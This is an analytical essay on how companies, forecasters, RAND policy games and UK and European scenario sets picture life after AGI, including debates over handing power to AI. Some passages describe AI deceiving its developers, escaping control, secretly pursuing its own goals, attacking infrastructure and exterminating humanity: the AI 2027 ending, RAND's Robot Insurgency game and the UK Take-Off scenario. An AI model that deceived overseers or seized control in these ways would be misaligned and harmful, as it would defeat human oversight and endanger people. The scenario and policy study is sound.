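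The proposal is most detailed about the machines. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a one in eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower number. Developers could pass a threshold only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. The limits are supposed to be relative to people, but perplexity alone doesn't measure how far a model is ahead of people in running a town or raising a child. Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than humans it was comfortable with AI becoming. He called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

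### Google DeepMind on economies and machines

Google DeepMind advertised for post-AGI research in 2025, and by summer 2026 it employed a Director of AGI Economics, Alex Imas. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies for managing the disruption. Jacobs and Imas consider how each would affect people's welfare and agency, whether governments could carry it out, and whether it would hold up in different scenarios. The last criterion matters because a policy designed for mild unemployment may be useless if nearly all paid work disappears. The essay also partly answers Hassabis's complaint at Davos, since both men are economists and his own company pays them to think about the effects of AGI.

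In June 2026, Google DeepMind researchers published *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a much longer report on the world after AGI. All fourteen list the company as an affiliation, and three also list universities. Most of the report is about machines, and the researchers ask how AI would continue to develop once it had reached the level of a median human. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as, at minimum, a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and does so in a tenth of the time or less.

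The report describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence. Developers could scale up existing methods or discover new ones, large groups of AI agents could become superintelligent together, or AI could improve itself recursively. Much of the report is about these routes and what might block them.

The calculation behind their forecasts is simple. Computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. Multiplied together, these give

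1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to 10. After ten years at that rate, effective computing power would be ten billion times greater, so for every copy of an AI that runs today, there could be more copies than there are people on Earth. Even if spending stopped growing, the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work would fall by at least a factor of four each year. Work that costs $1 billion today would cost a little under $1,000 in ten years. Genewein and colleagues warn that each growth rate is uncertain and that more advanced models may need far more computing power.

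Suppose an AI could do everything Nora does in a year, but the computing would cost $40,000 today (an invented figure). At the rate above, it would cost $10,000 next year and about $156 in four years. Nora can't live on $156 a year, so if her employer cared only about cost, she would have less than four years to find work that an AI couldn't do. Genewein and colleagues expect cheap cognitive work to affect jobs, education and politics, but they refer readers to Jacobs and Imas for its effects on the job market.

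They say more about how AI systems might live together than about how people would. Copies of an AI could share everything they learn and cooperate like the Borg in *Star Trek*. Varied specialist systems could instead organise themselves through something like a market, or digital minds could inhabit a virtual world where death would matter little because a backup could replace whoever dies. They call the question of "how thriving humans fit into the picture" even more important and more difficult, but treat it as beyond their scope.

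The paper's limited scope is reasonable, but it means this publication about the post-AGI world isn't evidence that people had thought about living in it. The paper also weakens one of the few specific things Hassabis said about purpose. Genewein and colleagues note that long space journeys would be much simpler for an AI, which can be switched off on the way, than for a biological intelligence, so machines may do most of the exploring.

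They make the point that if AI keeps improving after AGI, people may face a series of upheavals instead of one. A town that had just rebuilt its tax system around human-level AI might have to rebuild it again a few years later. The phrase "the day after AGI" could then mislead people into preparing for a single new way of life, when they would do better to build institutions that can change repeatedly.

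### Wang on "lazy thinking"

Alexandr Wang of Meta made the most direct criticism of the industry from inside it. In his post of 22 November 2026 announcing that superintelligence was arriving, he accused the industry of "lazy" thinking. He argued that people in AI treat superintelligence as inevitable and assume that the only problem is building it safely. TheWrap quotes his view that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, and that avoiding one probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path".

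This is close to Rosenberg's charge, but it comes from the leader of one of the laboratories. Wang, too, thinks that an answer about safety doesn't answer the question of what kind of future people want. His own answer is that all humans should have greater agency and empowerment. Almost anyone could support that goal, but he doesn't say what people with more agency would do from day to day, or who would pay them.

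Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* points out that he also does not say whether Meta's own approach belongs to the default path. Common Dreams reports that Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with the post's general argument but found "no hint of what alternative he has in mind". Fithian proposed that we stop training new frontier models and negotiate an international halt with China, so that society could adapt to the AI it already has.

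A follow-up post by Wang, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), partly answers the criticism. Wang concedes that leaders of other laboratories have said much the same, but insists that "this path is not inevitable". He mentions that Meta delayed its Muse model for months, and that Mark Zuckerberg has asked every laboratory to spend most of its computing power on serving customers instead of on self-improving AI. That is a real alternative for how companies use their machines, but Wang gives no figure for Meta, and the proposal leaves open how the customers would live.

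### Foresight or caution?

All this could be evidence that the companies are thinking ahead. OpenAI proposed a wealth fund and a shorter working week before superintelligence existed, and Google DeepMind hired economists to compare policies. Executives have also made uncomfortable predictions. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs is specific, and a company that only wanted to be popular would be unlikely to make it.

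A more suspicious reading is that companies stay general because details would lose them money or political support. If so, they should be specific about what others ought to do and vague about their own obligations. OpenAI's April paper fits this fairly well, since it specifies the number of hours for other employers' pilot schemes but not how much AI companies should pay into the fund. Wang criticises the industry without committing Meta to slow down. Lehane published his milder agenda after an election campaign in which voters had opposed data centres and worried about the cost of living. OpenAI also says that pausing its most capable models in September came at a "real competitive cost", so a company that makes binding promises alone may lose business to one that doesn't.

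The reported offer of shares counts against the suspicious reading, because giving up as much as 5 percent of a company is specific and expensive. Cost also can't explain why the companies are so vague about what would give people's lives meaning, since Hassabis could have spent ten minutes on how people might fill their days without committing Google to anything. More likely, he has no detailed answer or doesn't think it is his to give. At Davos he said that what happens next is for humanity to write, and many people would object if Google published an official account of the purpose of their lives.

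That restraint is reasonable for questions about purpose, but much less so for questions about money and staff, where the companies have information that nobody else has. Amodei told the Davos audience that Anthropic might come to need fewer people. If Anthropic published what it intends to offer the staff it no longer needs, for how long, and what they would do afterwards, outsiders could examine at least one detailed example of life after AI has taken over a job.

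## Two scenarios, AI 2027 and AI 2040

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a story in dated instalments about how superintelligence might arrive. They wrote in the introduction that very few people had tried to describe a plausible path through its development, and that they wanted to fill that gap. Rosenberg made a similar complaint that year about life after superintelligence. Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, followed with *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Both scenarios go beyond attitudes to superintelligence and give a worked-out picture.

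### How the AI Futures Project builds a scenario

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time. The first period ran from the present to the middle of 2025, and they based each later one on what would follow from the last, until they reached an ending. Then they discarded that draft and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies, and collected comments from more than a hundred people.

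Working forward like this makes it hard to skip a step. An essayist can write that AI will transform the economy and stop there, but a scenario writer who has just given a company a million artificial programmers has to decide what its rivals do that month, whether a foreign government steals the program, and what the White House does when it finds out. In the post that launched *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project says the point was to work things out step by step instead of relying on "high-level abstractions like doom or utopia".

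The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the first scenario and some of the second, gives a political reason in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He says a government has to know what it is aiming for, whether it wants to regulate AI or only react to it, and he thinks people "can't even visualize what AI going well could look like". This extends Rosenberg's charge to politicians.

### The two endings of AI 2027

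The story has two endings, which Alexander sums up as "oligarchy or extinction". They split in late 2027, when a fictional American company finds evidence that its best AI is deceiving it. In one ending, the company carries on because it fears losing its lead over China, and the AI systems gradually take control and wipe out humanity with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, the company switches to AI systems whose reasoning it can read, and a small committee of officials and executives keeps control of superintelligence.

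Most of AI 2027 is about laboratories, computer chips, spies and heads of government. Ordinary people appear briefly as junior programmers who can't find work or as protesters in Washington, and they get a few paragraphs only near the end of the happier branch. By then robots are everywhere, a basic income and foreign aid have ended poverty even in poor countries, and people with the right investments have become extremely rich. Some people do makeshift government jobs. Many settle into consumption, others turn to religion, and most can ask a superintelligent adviser on their phone what to do with their lives. AI 2027 presents the adviser as a comfort, whereas Rosenberg expects much the same device to cause an identity crisis. AI 2027 mentions that people might want a public debate about alternatives, but in the story the government mostly leaves everyone to manage alone.

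Because they had given dates and quantities, they could check their own predictions. Early in 2026 they compared their predictions for 2025 with events and found that progress on the things they could measure had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate the fork, which they had placed 30 months after publication, would come after about 46 months (30 / 0.65), in early 2029.

That was before METR's November report on research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #194*, Kokotajlo's baseline now puts the intelligence explosion in 2027, the year Kokotajlo and his co-authors originally chose. Mowshowitz thinks people have changed their forecasts too much in response to the report.

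### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a recommendation, not a prediction. As Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten, the team assumed that America has foresight and makes only good decisions, while all other countries behave realistically, which includes trying to thwart America when that serves their interests. The story runs year by year to 2040, with more than a dozen supplements on subjects such as verification and economics.

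At its centre is an agreement between the United States and China. Neither trusts the other, so they need terms that hold even if both cheat as much as they can:

1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies can design them and only a few factories can make them.
2. They find the existing chips from customer records and from the enormous electricity use of large data centres. The team estimates that they could locate 98.5 percent.
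3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing.

China agrees partly because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie is an improvement.

Each side could still hide about 1.5 percent of its chips and train a dangerous AI on them. The team calculates that a hidden project of that size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, so the agreement has a deadline. Treaties also break down by themselves, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. The two governments therefore raise the permitted ability of AI together through the early 2030s, then pause in the middle of the decade at about the level of the best human experts. Billions of copies of these systems then work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the agreement.

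A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that controlling chips is useless if somebody publishes a way to run superintelligence on modest hardware. He wanted penalties for spreading new research. A team member replied that Plan A already includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The team also sketches a much longer halt, Plan S, which the same member thinks "might even be better than Plan A".

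### Nora in 2036

Nora, the small-town bookkeeper with two children, does the kind of office work that AI takes over early in the story. Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes the scenario's 2033 figure of 60 million AI agents running continuously at 20 times human speed. They do the work of 1.2 billion people working round the clock, or about 5 billion people working 40 hours a week (1.2 billion × 168 / 40), which is more than today's global labour force.

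Nora's income now comes from a "citizen's dividend". Alexander puts it at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. If children receive it too, the family gets $75,000 in 2033 and $4.8 million in 2035.

The second sum, $1.6 million a person, is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan. Paying it to 340 million Americans would cost $544 trillion a year, about 18 times present US output. Yet governments in Plan A limit growth to one doubling a year, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo. Output would have to double a little more than four times to reach $544 trillion, and the dividend would then use up all of it. Webull puts the dividend for 2035 at $1 million, which would still cost 11 times present output. Alexander notes that the amounts are adjusted for extreme deflation, so comparing them with a present salary may not mean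 much.

The general direction is clearer than the exact amounts. In a footnote, the team expects world output to grow roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of about 70 percent a year. If that is roughly right, Nora can afford almost anything that machines can make, but she may not be able to afford a house by the sea, because everyone who might bid against her gets the dividend too.

American voters introduce the dividend, but they don't fully control its size. The team ties it to the production of computing power, which governments limit through an international trading scheme, so negotiators in Beijing could affect Nora's income more than anything she does. She can vote for a party that promises a larger dividend, and she will probably consult an AI forecaster first, since the team credits such tools with improving voters' choices.

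Nora can no longer go on strike or move to a better employer, though. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* compares ways of giving citizens more control over the machines that support them. A basic income gives them the least. A democratically run wealth fund that votes its shares gives them more, as does transferring capital directly to each citizen. In the extreme case, each citizen would own particular equipment fitted with a kill switch, so Nora could shut hers off if a government stopped listening to her. Under Plan A she receives a payment that Alexander admits is a basic income. He was warned to use a different name for it, which may poll better.

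By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. Nora's three children will probably be adults by then. If the remaining jobs fell to adults at random, there would be about a 78 percent chance (0.92³) that none of the three had one. Alexander calls this part of the story a "pleasant fantasy", in which AI cures diseases, various social ills end and there are probably flying cars. Factories full of new technology stay in special economic zones, so nobody builds one behind Nora's house. Rodriguez and Cox say that people's material needs are more than met but that the social upheaval is harder.

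The team has therefore answered how a family with no earnings would pay its rent, a question AI Impacts never asked its researchers. The answer has several connected steps, and an economist can dispute each of them. Alexander's account is much less clear about how the family would live. Nora's daughter might want to know whether to go to university and what it would prepare her for. Nora might want to know who gets the remaining jobs and whether they look down on everyone else.

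### Handing over the "sovereignty layer"

Plan A ends with a handover to AI that is limited at first. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AI systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons, which the team calls the sovereignty layer. People keep the policy layer, so an American president still makes the day-to-day decisions. But if someone attempts a coup and tries to launch the missiles, the AI refuses.

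The boundary between layers isn't obvious. A government that cut off the dividend to an unpopular minority would be setting policy, but also doing something close to a coup against people with no other income. Whether the AI would step in matters a great deal to a family like Nora's.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, Alexander defends the broader idea of handover. He first distinguishes it from successionism, the view that AI should take over even if it kills people or overrides their interests. He calls that view very bad. Supporters of handover put human interests first and think aligned AI in positions of control might serve those interests well. In his liberal view, the state is a service provider that supplies public order, redistribution and other good things. If machines would do this better than people, he sees no more reason to refuse them than to refuse robot garbage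 collectors.

His most persuasive argument is about soldiers:

1. Elected leaders who would like to be tyrants can't get away with it, because they need workers to run the economy and soldiers to obey them.
2. AI will probably replace both.
3. Someone then has to command the AI soldiers. If it is the president, the president can seize power at any time, and if several officials must agree, they can seize it together.
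4. The AI soldiers should therefore be loyal to democracy itself instead of to any person or group.

He calls this "Kemalist AI". The name brings to mind the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic. That army's history also shows the danger, since it overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 in the republic's name. Even if a well-aligned AI had no ambitions of its own, as Alexander could reply, it would still have to judge when democracy is in danger, and an elected government might disagree with its judgment.

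Kemalist AI is the weakest of five proposals. In "President Claude", Americans amend the constitution and elect an AI that is wiser, kinder and more honest than the human candidates. In "Parliament of Angels", each citizen trains an AI to negotiate and vote as they would with more knowledge and time, and can overrule it. Parekh (2026) lists the other two in *AI* as "Night Watchman" and "God". Teslo understands Alexander to prefer "God", in which people who are satisfied that a godlike AI is aligned ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. She doubts that anyone could ever establish that such an AI is aligned.

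### Consent, democracy and usefulness

Teslo also can't see where most of humanity would give its consent. In two of Alexander's proposals people do consent, at least at the start, because they elect the AI president and can overrule their AI representatives. But a vote to hand over power is weak consent if nobody can reverse it. Alexander himself describes giving the army to AI as "more final" than today's dependence on soldiers. Someone born in 2045 would live under her parents' decision. People born under an ordinary constitution also inherit earlier decisions, but they can campaign to amend it.

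Plan A does worse on this point than President Claude. The United States and China negotiate the terms, and Alexander describes all other countries, home to about four-fifths of humanity, as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a legitimate process would start earlier, with whether to build such machines at all. The team does at least offer Plan S to a public that would rather wait, but it recommends Plan A.

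Amodei joined the dispute after Axios reported in late November that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes his reply in full. Amodei writes that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it decides faster and better than democracy. Even if they were right, he says, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

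Alexander could answer that voters already choose leaders for their competence and character, and that people die because of bad leaders. The two men disagree about whether self-government has any value beyond its results. Amodei would object to having no part in making laws even if an AI made excellent ones, whereas most residents don't mind having no part in collecting the garbage if the service is excellent.

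Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's essays, and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, that he supports handover. Mowshowitz, however, finds the reply consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. Williams also passes on Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover. This is an opponent's impression, not a survey result, but it gives some idea of what she means by "many".

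Teslo's other complaint, that nobody can explain how people would remain useful to one another, is about automation. In Plan A, 92 percent of Americans have no job by 2037, when people still run the government and the handover is about three years away. A country that refused to give AI any political power could have the same problem. Amodei suggests that people might keep some activities for themselves even when AI does them better, because they want to stay engaged in what matters to them. This could also answer Teslo's complaint if the activities involve other people. For example, the altos in a village choir would know the choir needs them even if a machine sang better. None of Alexander's five proposals bears on whether such activities could do for most adults what jobs do now.

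Refusing a handover may not be enough to avoid one. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, giving his own views rather than the company's, describes a firm whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital. If its managers only slow it down, competition gives them a reason to give up control. If this happens across the economy, people lose control of it without anyone having voted for that. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in charge with the help of AI systems that monitor other AI systems. According to Mowshowitz, this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. The only less doomed alternative to handover that Mowshowitz knows of is not building superintelligence. OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence's capabilities relative to people is an attempt to find another.

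### Is the detail misleading?

People tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less likely to come true. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although its event could not be more probable than the first group's.

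The danger is much greater in a story that runs for fourteen years. The probability of a whole sequence is

P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × P(A₃ given A₁ and A₂) × …

If a plan has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole plan has about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of succeeding. A reader who finds every step plausible may be surprised that the plan will probably fail.

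The AI Futures Project accepts this. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if the plan is followed. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 4 to 17 percent that the world follows the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo compares the plan to Russian roulette but thinks every alternative is worse.

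False precision is a separate problem, and it affected the forecast behind *AI 2027*. In 2025 the blogger titotal criticised a version of the forecasting model in which each doubling of the length of task that AI could complete took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months, all the doublings that will ever happen take

*d* + 0.9*d* + 0.81*d* + … = *d* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*d*.

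With *d* at 4.5 months, the model reaches infinitely long tasks after 45 months, whether AI starts with tasks of one minute or one day. The assumption about acceleration therefore largely determined the result, and evidence about what AI could currently do made surprisingly little difference. Eli Lifland, a co-author, accepted some of the criticisms, and the team later built a new model.

A plan can also do harm if it is wrong about how fast AI will advance. Alexander writes that if AI is only going to produce a few clever inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and none of this matters. A reader on Astral Codex Ten objected that it would matter, because Plan A would have delayed those inventions for nothing. Another replied that even without an AI takeover, a few people could gain extreme power or everyone else could gradually lose theirs, so the precautions might still be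 worthwhile.

Alexander's main defence of Plan A is that it is meant as a minimum standard. When a politician promises a retraining programme or a ban on data centres, voters can ask where it would lead by 2040 and whether that would be better than Plan A. The detail also helps critics. Because the plan specifies who owns what, a reader of the launch post could see that private companies still own the AI throughout. He asked why a government that believed in superintelligence would allow this when American law already offers ways to take the companies over.

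## RAND's games and government scenarios

In a policy game, participants decide what to do next in a scenario they didn't write, and their colleagues can object. RAND has been running such games about AGI since at least the spring of 2025. It calls them "Day After" games, a name that is more than thirty years old and wasn't chosen in response to Rosenberg.

### From nuclear weapons to AGI

RAND developed the method for the US Air Force after the Cold War. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four series of exercises on nuclear crises in the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia. More than 200 officials, officers, analysts and journalists took part. Teams first advised the president on "the day of" a sudden change, such as Moscow losing control of its arsenal, and then on "the day after" someone used a nuclear weapon. Finally, they went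 back months or years to "the day before" and asked what the United States could do to prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

Millot and his co-authors had considered a questionnaire but rejected it because the answers would depend too much on the wording and the percentages would look more precise than they were. Both problems affect the surveys of AI researchers, as the 69-year gap showed.

RAND later applied the method to attacks on computer networks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) explored these through an imaginary conflict with Iran. The AGI version is shorter, with 10 to 16 people playing for two hours without preparing. The story takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that they chose crises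 because they expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly in response to crises, not through laws made in advance.

Around the time RAND published its first results in October 2025, Rich Girven reported that his team had run 52 games on nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. That is less time than one full-time employee works in a year, but the games included hundreds of points of view. RAND now says it has run hundreds of simulations, according to its page *"Day After" AGI Games*.

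### One game from a player's seat

In the Robot Insurgency game, a retired Treasury official might play the Treasury Secretary alongside about a dozen other players. The facilitator, as National Security Advisor, opens a meeting of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on security. An expert tells them that someone has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the country, and that 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

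She and her colleagues have to recommend a response anyway. In the four games that Smith and colleagues describe, players found that the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move on Taiwan. If an AI had escaped control, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. So they looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Our Treasury Secretary might ask what a shutdown would do to banks and wages. Players wanted estimates of such side effects but had none.

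The second turn takes place a week later. The government now knows that the attackers are AI agents acting on their own. The agents are spreading through the world's computer systems and have begun to take over factories, and nobody knows what they want. Players discussed counterattacks ranging from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In two games they also argued about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Some thought the threat justified it, while others feared that people would smash equipment the country needed to recover. The facilitator ends by asking the players to reconsider their first decisions, and in some games asks what anyone could have done beforehand.

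The players had to follow consequences through several steps, which none of the polls required, but they were thinking about the first week of an emergency. They discussed ordinary people mainly as a public that might panic or take matters into its own hands. Smith and colleagues report that players also indicated that the United States had not done the thinking needed to plan a response. By the players' account, then, the government had not reached the fourth level of the scale even for the emergency.

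Several of RAND's other scenarios are emergencies too. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a game in which China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and an American company claims to have reached it already and asks the US government for help. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players asked for better biological surveillance and early warning.

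RAND has also held a workshop much closer to Rosenberg's question. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* describes how 12 participants considered two versions of human flourishing with AI in 2045. In one, called Rising Choir, AI helps communities produce what they need locally and govern themselves by direct democracy. RAND's team wrote the other, The Singularis, as a less decentralised alternative. Participants could compare the two ways of living and ask which they would prefer, without first having to stop a war or an epidemic.

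### Twenty-six games about work and money

The most relevant crisis games are the 26 on economic and social disruption that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) combines their results. The players came from the United States, Europe and Asia. Some had worked in government, some led companies or civil society groups, and others were specialists in AI policy or researchers at think tanks.

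Players took part in one of two scenarios, Economic Crisis or Business and Civil Society. In the second, they played business and civil society leaders (Society Speaks, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario*, 2026). These roles matter because a company can decide whom to dismiss, and a church or charity can decide whom to help, long before Congress passes a law. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five RAND exercises, interviews and earlier research to examine what such organisations could do when governments act too slowly.

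In nearly all of the 26 games, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining, unemployment insurance or job programmes could respond. They feared that income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed public support. They also repeatedly worried that a few AI companies might grow powerful enough to resist oversight and capture the political process. Players could not resolve how quickly to adopt AI in competition with China, because moving fast to keep up could worsen unrest at home, while the United States could lose its economic and geopolitical position if it slowed down.

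RAND recommends that governments:

- monitor the labor market in real time, and authorise emergency spending in advance that starts once job losses pass a set threshold;
- learn to evaluate the most advanced AI systems themselves instead of relying on what the companies report;
- write playbooks for dealing with dominant AI companies, from sharing information to emergency intervention;
- test shorter working weeks, a basic income, national service and more paid care work before a crisis leaves no time to deliberate;
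- coordinate taxes on AI and trade measures with other countries so that capital doesn't simply move abroad.

OpenAI had proposed automatic support thresholds and a shorter working week in April 2026. The agreement is some evidence, though not very strong, that these are sensible ideas, because people who work on AI policy read the same papers and attend the same meetings. The fourth recommendation is the most useful for ordinary life after AGI. A town that had tried national service for two years would know whether people found it worthwhile or only put up with it for the money.

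### What players can and can't tell us

Problems that players warn about, such as a loss of tax revenue, still need to be measured. Suppose, using invented figures, that an economy produces 100 units of income, 60 in wages and 40 in profits, and the government taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 15 percent. It collects 18 from wages and 6 from profits, or 24 in total. Then AI reduces wages to 40 but raises total income to 120, so profits double to 80. The government now collects 12 from each, so its total revenue is still 24.

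The players would be right that revenue from wages had collapsed, since it fell by a third. Total revenue would not have changed, but the government would probably need to spend more on people without work. If companies moved half of their profits abroad, revenue would drop to 18, a quarter less than before. The size of the problem therefore depends on growth, the tax rate on profits and where companies report them, which are questions that players can identify but not answer in two hours.

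The players aren't a representative group either. In the four Robot Insurgency games, 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND or other organisations, and the other 17 were current or former officials. In one game, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND wanted a variety of backgrounds and invited people for their experience, which is a reasonable way to collect ideas but a poor way to find out what officials generally think. Each two-hour game had 10 to 16 players, so even without briefings, each player could speak for an average of only 7.5 to 12 minutes.

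The choice of scenario also affects the findings. Smith and colleagues emphasised the loss of control over AI, and their players asked for ways to trace, study and attack a rogue AI. Players who face an economic crisis will ask for economic emergency measures. These requests show what players would want in a given situation, but not how likely that situation is.

In the Robot Insurgency games, notetakers recorded the capabilities that players requested and some that the discussion only implied. For the 26 economic games, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes, and staff then checked the result for accuracy and completeness. This process would keep a worry that came up in every game but could easily lose an unusual idea from one player. RAND could reduce this doubt by publishing how many games each point came up in. It used AI even more heavily for Sarma and colleagues' report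 on forecasting, which three language models mostly drafted under researchers' direction.

The older games suggest that the method is good for identifying options and obstacles. Millot and colleagues made no claim of statistical relevance, but believed they had found the main schools of thought in Washington. One of their exercises produced three options for the Soviet nuclear arsenal: Russia could take all the weapons, the former republics could control them jointly, or several republics could become nuclear powers. Russia ended up taking them all. Millot and colleagues had also warned that Ukraine might ask for American security guarantees before it gave up its weapons, and in 1994 Ukraine accepted security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia as part of such a deal. The games did not show which option would win or whether the assurances would hold.

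Playing can also change the players' minds. Molander and colleagues observed that people almost always took cyberattacks more seriously as their exercise went on. The same happened to the researchers themselves, who found more hard problems without solutions the longer they worked on the subject. Perhaps people learn that they had underestimated a danger, or perhaps two hours with colleagues and a frightening story would make almost any danger look worse. RAND could ask players in its AGI games the same questions before the game, afterwards and six months later. If they were still worried but had changed nothing at work, the game would have changed their attitude, and perhaps helped them picture the problem, without giving them a plan.

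### The UK's five scenarios for 2030

British officials have written scenarios that other departments can use to test their policies. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June with help from the AI Security Institute and the technology ministry, updates a set from 2023. For the original set, officials and more than 70 experts identified five major uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, giving 32 combinations. They discarded those that didn't make sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five. For the update, officials rewrote the scenarios and added the displacement of workers as a sixth uncertainty, because reviewers had objected to treating it as part of how widely people use AI.

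| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Work and growth |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Job losses mainly in junior and routine roles, little extra growth |
| Open Frontier | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Considerable job losses, modest extra growth |
| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | Some job losses, many new jobs, an economic boom |
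| Transformation Economy | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | Unemployment at recession levels, gains mostly cancelled out |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Unemployment above recession levels, rapid growth |

The AI in Take-Off is AGI by most definitions and very close to superintelligence. From 2029, it outperforms experts at virtually everything, but by a significant margin only in certain domains. The leading system has secretly developed its own goals and controls critical infrastructure. The main story ends in 2030, after people have lived with such AI for about a year, and a shorter outlook extends to 2040.

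The officials do describe daily life in that year, when people talk to AI for hours a day and depend heavily on its advice. Many young people prefer AI companions to human friends, some campaigners demand rights for machines, and people question what education is for. Managers still sign off on important decisions but almost always approve AI recommendations they struggle to understand. The government considers this a plausible future for its own country, and Rosenberg predicted much the same dependence.

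The economic stories are more detailed. The Transformation Economy scenario contains a milder version of the Michigan woman's argument that robots don't buy consumer goods. Unemployment and falling wages reduce spending so much that they cancel almost all the growth that advanced AI should have brought, and many of the profits go abroad. In Take-Off, an investment boom and rich people's spending on luxuries keep the economy growing while millions are out of work. Both stories are coherent, but an economist would want to know how much the rich would have to spend to turn the first into the second.

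The re-employment figure seems less worked out. In both of these scenarios, exactly half of the people who lose their jobs to AI find new ones. It would be surprising if that share were the same when AI matches the average person as when it beats nearly every expert. The figure looks like a placeholder, unless physical and face-to-face work absorbs the same share of people in both cases because robots are still catching up.

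The Government Office for Science admits that its six uncertainties don't focus explicitly on social effects, and suggests that policymakers explore subjects such as loneliness, job satisfaction and education further. It also deliberately leaves out any action by the UK government, so that departments can test their own ideas against each scenario. The outlook for Take-Off suggests that people may no longer be able to exchange their work for a living, which could fundamentally challenge the social contract, but it leaves ministers to propose a new one. The scenarios are therefore at the third level of the scale by design, and will lead to a plan only if a department uses them to write one. The office says departments across government have used the earlier set to test policies, which is encouraging, though changing a budget in response to a scenario is harder.

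### A European set with different priorities

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, built a set of scenarios called *Advanced AI Possible Futures* between August 2024 and April 2025. It started with 25 factors that might affect important decisions about AI and reduced them to nine, such as whether AI can speed up AI research threefold, whether anyone has solved alignment, and whether China is less than a year behind the United States. Each factor is either true or false, giving 512 combinations. The team removed those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

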